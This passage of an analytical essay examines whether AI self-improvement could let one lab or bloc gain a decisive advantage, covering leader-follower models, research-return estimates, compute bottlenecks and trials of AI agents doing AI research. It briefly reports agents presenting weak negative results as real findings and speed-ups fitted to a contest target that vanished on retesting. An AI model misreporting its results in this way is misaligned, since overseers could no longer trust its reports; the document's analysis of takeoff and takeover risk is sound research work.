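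The argument works only if the leading project can keep its innovations secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research sped up enormously, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. He also didn't think the leading project would have to sell its innovations, since investors, a parent company or a government might fund it for about five years. He thought that if takeoff was gradual, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over the world.

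England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo argued that it failed because a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project does, and has decades to do so.

He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead measured in clock time. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the field gains 100 ideas a month. The project is then three months ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a month, the same 300 ideas put the project about nine days ahead.

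Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. He then supposed that the leading project makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, which acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks sharply. He concluded that holding a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

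The retraction is persuasive about the lead measured in time, but it doesn't settle whether time is the measure that matters. When a reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas instead, he answered "maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". In the spillover example above, the follower's lag falls from 3.5 months to one month while the leader's capability advantage grows. A military planner or a customer might care more about the capability advantage than the lag.

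He also made an exception for a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought this share would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. So the outcome depends heavily on how much of the field's progress happens inside one firm and stays there.

Automation might make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that once AIs do the research, no human will know the important secrets, so human spies will have nobody to recruit or replace. The commenter also expected the side further ahead in AI to be much harder to hack. In the two-firm model, s would then fall while p and the growth rate rose, which is the best combination for the leader. But this is an informed guess, and the commenter assumes that the owner can control its AIs well enough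 to stop them leaking.

### Whether rivals speed up at the same time

Ord warns that a faster loop widens the gap between the leader and a rival some months behind. His warning assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind, which depends on whether firms speed up one after another or all at once.

Suppose p is 1, k is 0.7 a year for both firms and the ratio between them is 1.25, which puts the follower 3.8 months behind. AI then takes over enough of the research to make k ten times higher. If each firm gets this boost only when its own model is good enough, the leader gets it 3.8 months before the follower. By the time the follower speeds up, the ratio has grown to about 9.3. But if both firms get the boost on the same day, because both can use the same AI research assistant, the ratio stays at 1.25 and the follower's lag drops to about 12 days.

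Commercial access to models makes the second outcome more likely, and it might even favour the follower. If a leader uses each of its models to build the next and sells access to the newest one, a rival could rent that model and use it to build a better one without having paid to develop the generations in between.

However, the leader doesn't have to sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own researchers and offer the public a weaker one, a narrowly specialised one, or finished products. It could also limit how much each customer uses, which would hinder a rival that wanted to run thousands of AI researchers at once. Contracts could forbid customers from building competing models, although the leader might struggle to enforce them. Theft of the model itself would get round all of these precautions.

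The longer the leader keeps its best model private, the more it costs. If the follower's own best model is four months behind the leader's and the leader delays each release by two months, the released model is still better than the follower's and well worth renting. The leader has to wait more than four months to leave the follower nothing worth renting. But then its public model is worse than the follower's, assuming the follower releases at once. The leader would lose customers, and so have less money for computers, unless somebody else covered the loss. Full secrecy is therefore easiest for a firm that has patient investors, government backing, or a lead so long that it can delay and still sell the best product.

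Secrecy also cuts a firm off from the small insights of others, as Hanson argued in the 2008 debate. He expected developers to trade and share improvements, and so to grow more or less together. In the model, selling improvements raises the leader's k because the revenue pays for more research, but it also raises s because rivals learn what works. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

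How concentrated power becomes also depends on the kind of feedback loop. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a loop that runs on software alone would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress also required better chip designs, firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share in the gains, because they hold essential parts of the chip supply chain. If it required many more chip factories, power would spread across a broad industrial base.

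The length of each cycle supports the same conclusion. A firm four months ahead could complete a three-month training run before its nearest rival started its own, but it could not build a chip factory in that time.

### A model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled this contest for the research organisation RAND, with two rival economic blocs in place of two firms. He tracks the gap between them in technology and the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc puts AI to work. Leaving aside hardware limits and any temporary head start, and using simpler letters than his, the core of the model is

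change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap.

The number a is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than diffusion helps the follower, and negative if diffusion has the larger effect. It plays the same role as (p − 1) × growth rate − s in the two-firm model, except that Sytsma keeps it constant over time. The number b measures how much deployment improves technology, since use at scale produces data and experience, and c measures how much better technology encourages deployment. The number d is negative because followers tend to catch up in adopting a technology.

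Both gaps shrink if a + d is below zero and a × d is larger than b × c. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would close by itself. But b and c are both 0.9, so b × c is 0.81 while a × d is only 0.04, and the leader pulls away. A bloc could therefore gain a lasting advantage without self-improving AI, if widespread use taught it enough and each improvement led to much wider use.

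This pure form is rare because hardware is limited. As deployment grows, chips and data centres run short, and the leader then stays ahead by spending its extra income on more of them.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. The blocs converged in about 20% of them, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities, and he does not present them as forecasts. He drew a from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60% of the runs started with a technology gap that reinforced itself. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive a. He set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra research speed would be unavailable to the follower. This assumption, an input to the model, is the disputed third step of the fast-takeoff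 argument.

The comparisons between runs are more useful. Lengthening the initial head start from 3 to 24 months left the share of converging runs at about 20%, because a head start doesn't change the feedback. But the longer head start made outcomes more extreme. When investment responded quickly, it raised the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. In the diverging runs that stayed below a hundredfold gap, the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average. Sytsma also notes that if followers tried harder to catch up as the gap grew, the gap would level off at some large size.

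### Diminishing returns to computing power

The leader's advantage may also shrink because each addition of resources improves a model less than the last. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that these diminishing returns will bring models trained on small budgets close to the best ones.

They start from a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Earlier experiments had found that loss falls with training compute in a regular way:

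loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is the number of computing operations used in training. No model can get below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times more computing power removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leading developer, whose spending on a training run starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. At first the leader's growing budget opens a gap between their models, but later both models approach the same floor and the gap closes.

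With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten years. By then the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. The timing depends on how quickly returns diminish. With an older estimate of the relationship between computing power and loss, the gap peaks after about ten years.

Loss matters only if it reflects useful ability, so Gundlach and colleagues convert it into scores on a broad multiple-choice test. They again find that the gap opens and then closes. The leader's advantage lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost about the same to run, the best had moved close to the overall leaders by 2025. But they had only parameter counts as a rough guide to training budgets, and on that measure the gap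 looked constant or even seemed to be widening.

The convergence depends on every model having the same fixed objective, predicting human text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, weakens that assumption. Human writing no longer sets a shared floor on error, and a developer whose model has mastered one set of tasks can move on to harder ones. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are unsure whether their model applies to systems trained on such tasks or on AI-generated data. Returns may still diminish on each task, since no model can succeed more than 100% of the time, but a developer that catches up on last year's tasks may still be behind the leader on newer ones.

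Small differences between models can also matter more in long tasks. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and another in 0.5%, and that any mistake ruins the work. They perform almost equally well on a single step, but on a task of 200 steps the first succeeds about 13% of the time and the second about 37%. Much of AI research consists of long tasks, although a researcher who can notice and fix mistakes would narrow the difference. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about competitive games, in which a slightly better player may win most matches. They add that returns may diminish there too, as players approach perfect play.

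Automated research raises a more basic problem for the model, in which algorithmic progress is a steady 2.8-fold gain that comes from outside and reaches everyone. In the fast-takeoff argument, the leader's AI produces that progress and the leader keeps it. If the leader kept all of it and the meek developer gained only from better hardware, the same formula would give a gap of about 0.49 after ten years instead of 0.09. But if automation raised algorithmic progress to tenfold a year and everyone still shared it, the gap would peak at only about 0.12 after two years, and convergence would come sooner.

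## Estimates of the loop's strength from research and computing data

Whether a fully automated loop would speed up or fade depends on r, the returns to research, and several groups have tried to measure it. The simplest method divides one growth rate by another:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

If efficiency doubles every two years while research effort doubles every six, efficiency doubles three times for each doubling of effort, so r is 3. The method works only if both growth rates have been fairly steady, because progress takes time to adjust to a change in effort.

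### Research in other fields

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors used this ratio in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Cunningham and colleagues cite it for the finding that industries need ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

The rising difficulty of research in those industries doesn't show that r is below 1. In the example above, research effort has to double every six years to hold the pace, yet r is 3. Rising difficulty means that β is above zero, but acceleration depends on whether β is smaller than λ. Bloom's team also measured inputs in dollars, which buy equipment as well as people. A loop running on a fixed stock of computers adds only labour, so its r is lower.

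Inputs are hard to measure even in well-studied fields. Bloom's team had to leave out the falling price of light because they couldn't add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the same problem in software. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone working on game-playing software worldwide. The narrow count can grow much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in inputs means a lower r. The paper adds that often no measure of inputs explains the data significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

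### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers in each subfield as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

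Paper counts miss help from neighbouring fields. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, for example, which owes much to computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also tried the inputs of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while language-model training became about three times more efficient each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. In continuously compounded growth rates, this gives

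r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This figure divides the whole field's progress by one company's inputs. Ho and Whitfill think that adding academic research, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly, would raise r. The mismatch also matters for the single-winner argument, because a firm that cut itself off from everyone else's ideas would have to produce all of that progress itself. No one has estimated r for such a firm.

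A more serious objection is that staff and computing power grew together over the few years covered by the data, so it is unclear from the data how much each contributed to progress. If much of the progress came from growing computing power, r overstates what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers. Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction by assuming that research effort responds to labour and computing power in proportion to their shares of spending. This gives labour a weight of one third and cuts their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.63. Even the top of the language-model interval falls to 1.07.

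Chan and colleagues calculate what the uncorrected values would imply. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so after full automation each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They assume that r stays at those levels and no other bottleneck emerges.

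The calculation depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the research effort raises output 2.6-fold. This value is odd because duplicated work should keep λ at or below 1. One possible explanation is that the estimate counts gains from more computing power as the result of people's work. If r stayed the same, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months with λ at 1 and about three years with λ at 0.6. With the correction for computing power, each doubling would take 46% longer than the last and progress would fade, though automation could still bring a large initial jump.

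Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which could make them too low. They also measure the efficiency of training, while the number of AI researchers a firm can run depends on the efficiency of running models. Economists developed the underlying equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

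### Whether labour can replace experiments

The correction for computing power assumes a particular trade-off between researchers and experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that trade-off from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

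Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing unless computing power grows too. Whitfill and Wu show that in the second case, automated research could become explosive without more computing power only if a fixed human staff could have done the same, which they consider fairly implausible.

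They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers.

- Counting computing power directly, they found an elasticity of 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and firms bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of research costs. That is how firms behave when the inputs are substitutes.
- Counting experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, they found −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. Firms paid for them anyway, which suggests that staff could not take their place.

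Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these answers. The direct count has better data. But if it were right, adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the adjustment changed it completely.

The data are also thin. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant. Josh You of Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, instead estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but a changing one could distort both results. The result of the direct count also depends on how computing is priced. With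 another pricing method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, although the margin of error includes 1.

Even if the inputs are complements, the speed-up could be large before it reaches its limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. That would ordinarily count as a fast takeoff. Giving labour and computing equal weight reproduces his figure, but the same formula with an elasticity of 0.5 allows at most a doubling. Estimates of the elasticity range from zero to 2.58, which is too wide a range to show which case applies.

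Experiments inside AI companies could help estimate the loop's strength. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

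A developer could work around a shortage of computing power if small experiments reliably showed what works in large training runs. The history of language models gives some reason to doubt that they do. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

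Researchers removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, they made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an older design, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested still left the total gain below 100-fold.

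Most of the missing gains seem to come from changes that help only in large training runs. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, it reaches 352-fold. Better guidance on dividing computing between model size and training text adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

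This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, and the study stops in 2023, before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, the finding weakens the case for a loop that runs on software alone. If past efficiency gains needed growing computing power, both the measured growth in efficiency and r overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of computers.

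It also makes r harder to define, because the numerator in the formula for r depends on which old model a researcher uses as the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with more computing power. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer.

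Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. If so, a firm with millions of AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but no quick way to tell which are best.

Gains that grow with scale favour the firms with the most computing power. A small developer can read about the transformer on the day its inventors publish it and still get much less from it than a large one. This doesn't protect the largest firms from one another, since each has enough computing power to use the others' published ideas at full scale.

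### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, combined several of these estimates to ask whether AI progress is already accelerating on its own. They used the condition given earlier, which requires the product of three quantities to be more than 1: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to software efficiency, and r.

They put r at about 1, because software efficiency, staff and experimental computing power had all been growing roughly threefold a year. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. They treated the exponential of the ECI score as the amount of capability and found an elasticity of about 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

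The remaining number is how much more research a firm gets done when its AI improves by one ECI point. To meet the condition, this increase must be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on this number, so they made a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain in a company survey. Spread evenly over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Reaching it would have taken a gain of nearly twelvefold.

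The gap between 9% and 15% looks comfortable, but plausible changes to the inputs can close it or make it much wider.

| Change to the calculation | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain achieved per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| r is 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates | 13% | 9% |
| r is 1.9, the highest of those estimates | 8% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
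| The uplift is twofold | 15% | 4% |
| The uplift is 1.4-fold | 15% | 2% |
| The uplift is fourfold but applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The tenfold growth rate is a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that covers all parts of AI development, not only the main training phase. The uplifts of 1.4 and 2 are the ends of the range that technical workers reported in a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

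I think the changes that widen the gap are better supported. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. It also describes how much AI helps people with their work, while the condition concerns total research effort, much of which is experiments. The r of 1.9 is not corrected for computing power. Research inputs may also now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

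An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have raised productivity by about 17%, enough to cross the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite this same calibration, so their statement is not separate evidence.

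### The speed of the frontier

If AI progress had begun to speed itself up strongly, the top ECI score should rise by more points each year. The rise did speed up once, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The score has since followed a roughly straight line. Epoch's September 2026 analysis puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

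AI research assistants are an unlikely cause of the change, which came roughly ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. A new method like this could raise the pace of progress once, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising it.

A sceptic can point out that the line stayed straight while AI went from giving engineers no proven help to writing much of their code. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency adds about 7 ECI points a year. If research effort had really quadrupled and software progress had risen in proportion, software would have added 28 points a year, or 11 if the uplift applied only to the third of research effort that is labour. No rise close to 28 is visible, though a rise to 11 could be hard to see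 if it happened only in recent months.

But each doubling of efficiency adds about the same number of points to this index, so a straight line means that efficiency is growing exponentially, not by the same amount each year. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping up that growth takes more and more research. AI might be supplying part of the additional research and preventing a slowdown. The straight line would then be a sign that the loop is working, but not that it can sustain itself.

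Growing human and computing inputs could also explain the line. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In their calibration, that growth in training compute adds 9 or 10 points a year. Software adds another 7, for a total of 16 or 17, slightly more than the observed pace, so explaining the line requires no special contribution from AI. This is only a rough check, since the same sum gives about twice the pace observed before April 2024.

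A strong acceleration might look like ordinary progress at first, but it would eventually be obvious. Chan and colleagues assume a faster starting rate of software progress, equivalent to about 12 ECI points a year. In their full-automation scenario, software alone would be adding about 120 points a year after 17 months.

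## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

The weakest number in the threshold calculation was how much more research a firm gets done when its AI improves. Some controlled tests address this by comparing people working with and without AI. Others give an AI agent (a model that can run programs and work by itself for hours or days) a research task and compare its results with people's.

### Trials with software developers

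METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. It covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks, according to the blog post *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). The developers described each task before starting it, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI use. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

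METR measured that slowdown with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 it began a second trial, which gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the newcomers 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

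By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less incentive to do so. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long a single task had taken.

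The missing tasks are mostly those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models cause "material acceleration", but the trial gives little idea of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a large benefit. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These figures are far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although they come from the tasks that developers were still willing to submit.

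Open-source maintenance also differs from AI research. The developers already knew what needed fixing and could usually check the result on an ordinary computer. An AI researcher who writes code faster still has to choose a promising experiment, wait for the computers to run it and find out whether the result holds in a much larger model.

### Speeding up a training program

Anthropic tests its models on a task closer to that work, in which each model tries to speed up code that trains a small language model. By the company's own figures, the average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

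The trend is strong evidence that models have improved at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. A gain that large is possible only if the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and a frontier developer's engineers have already spent years improving theirs. Anthropic also chose the problem, and each attempt can be timed and scored using little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but still do poorly at other engineering work, such as complex debugging.

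METR therefore chose a program that people had already worked hard to speed up. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. The record fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by 2026. METR (2026) reports that AI agents had received credit for four recent records by April 2026.

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (2026) compares agents with people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR interviewed two leading contributors and used an AI judge to estimate the work behind other records. It concluded that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement.

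METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve on a record of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed the programs again. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

These horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% improvement cost people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400 instead of $3,300. If it cost $1,000, the horizon would be only $120. The agents' actual gains were small and don't depend on this estimate.

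### Why agents gain quickly and then stall

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation for why agents can greatly improve a neglected program but barely improve a well-tuned one. It compares a research problem to a tree whose apples are improvements. A person can reach every apple, while a robot picks more cheaply but reaches only the low ones.

Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach. Let x_A and x_H be the amounts spent on the robot and the person, and let a and b be the rates at which they find unpicked apples. Then, in slightly simpler letters than the original,

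share of apples left = h × e^(−a·x_A − b·x_H) + (1 − h) × e^(−b·x_H).

Spending on either the robot or the person leaves fewer low apples unpicked, but only spending on the person leaves fewer high ones. In an invented example, the robot can reach 30% of the apples, and a dollar buys ten times as much searching from the robot as from the person (a is 1 and b is 0.1 per thousand dollars).

| Money spent | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by the person alone |
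|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $6,800 | 30% | 49% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon here is $3,400. Running the robot for twice as long adds about one percentage point, while paying the person for twice as long adds 20 points. A sensible manager would spend about the first $1,350 on the robot and the rest on people. This is why an agent that can replace one week of a person's work may still be unable to replace two weeks, however many copies the firm runs.

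The model fits both speed-up tests. Anthropic's task appears to have had most of its easy improvements still available. People had been improving the NanoGPT speedrun for almost two years, with some help from agents, before METR's runs began. The agents in those runs also found mostly easy improvements. The speedrun's maintainer judged roughly 70% of their ideas good enough to adopt but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

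Improvements that are harder to find can be worth much more. Human contributors to the speedrun invented Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which cut the training time by 21%. Other developers have since used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, which shows that an idea developed on a tiny model can work on a large one. Easier improvements can also be valuable when a firm is big enough. Cunningham and Shetty cite Google's report that its AlphaEvolve agent found a scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power.

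In the growth equations described earlier, a better AI raises the pace of research for as long as the firm uses it. In the apple-picking model, a new AI brings a single jump in progress, and people then continue at their old pace. Progress could still look smooth because developers release models often and human discoveries may put more simple improvements within the agents' reach. Whether the process can sustain itself depends on how many simple improvements remain.

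The model leaves out AI's help to human researchers and the computing power needed for experiments. In METR's runs, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. METR blames much of this on its own inefficient set-up, and one human contributor told it that the bottleneck had been ideas rather than computing power. But a NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, while testing a change to a frontier model's main training may take millions of dollars of computing. Trying hundreds of small variations, as agents tend to do, would then be very expensive.

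Gains would also be harder to verify in frontier models. Some of the agents' improvements were fitted so closely to the contest's exact target that the maintainer would have rejected them. METR could detect false gains by running the programs dozens of times, but no developer could afford to do that with a frontier model.

### Research without a ready-made score

In the speed-up tasks, someone else had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left those decisions to the agents. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips and full access to the web. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on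 the same questions, then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.

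Feedback from AI reviewers didn't fix the agents' work. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

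A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's own agent software, reproduced nearly all of these failures. But the model made the opposite budgeting mistake. R&D World reports that it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, which left about 100 hours it could no longer use.

Two papers and one rerun are a small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A firm doesn't need agents that can produce a publishable paper, because its staff can choose the questions and leave the engineering to the agents.

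How much that division of labour would help depends on how long the human part takes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, warns that making some parts of research a hundred times faster may barely speed up research as a whole.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got a much better result from the same Claude model by giving it benchmarks to aim for. They asked teams of agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs, in small open-weight models. The agents read earlier research, devised a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the scores and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, including on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on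 models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to devise a method. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which Chen and colleagues accept biases it upwards. They don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

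In a more even comparison, agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well, so human guidance added nothing noticeable once the task came with a score. People had still chosen the problems and built the benchmarks, so the agents didn't have to judge what to measure. That judgement is much of what agents lacked in the NeurIPS test.

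In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a model to improve its stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher on the ECI. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

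This is the only one of these tests in which AI worked on a frontier-scale successor. The AI did well, but it improved the successor's behaviour rather than its capability. A more honest model is not necessarily a better researcher, and only better research would strengthen the feedback loop. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks.

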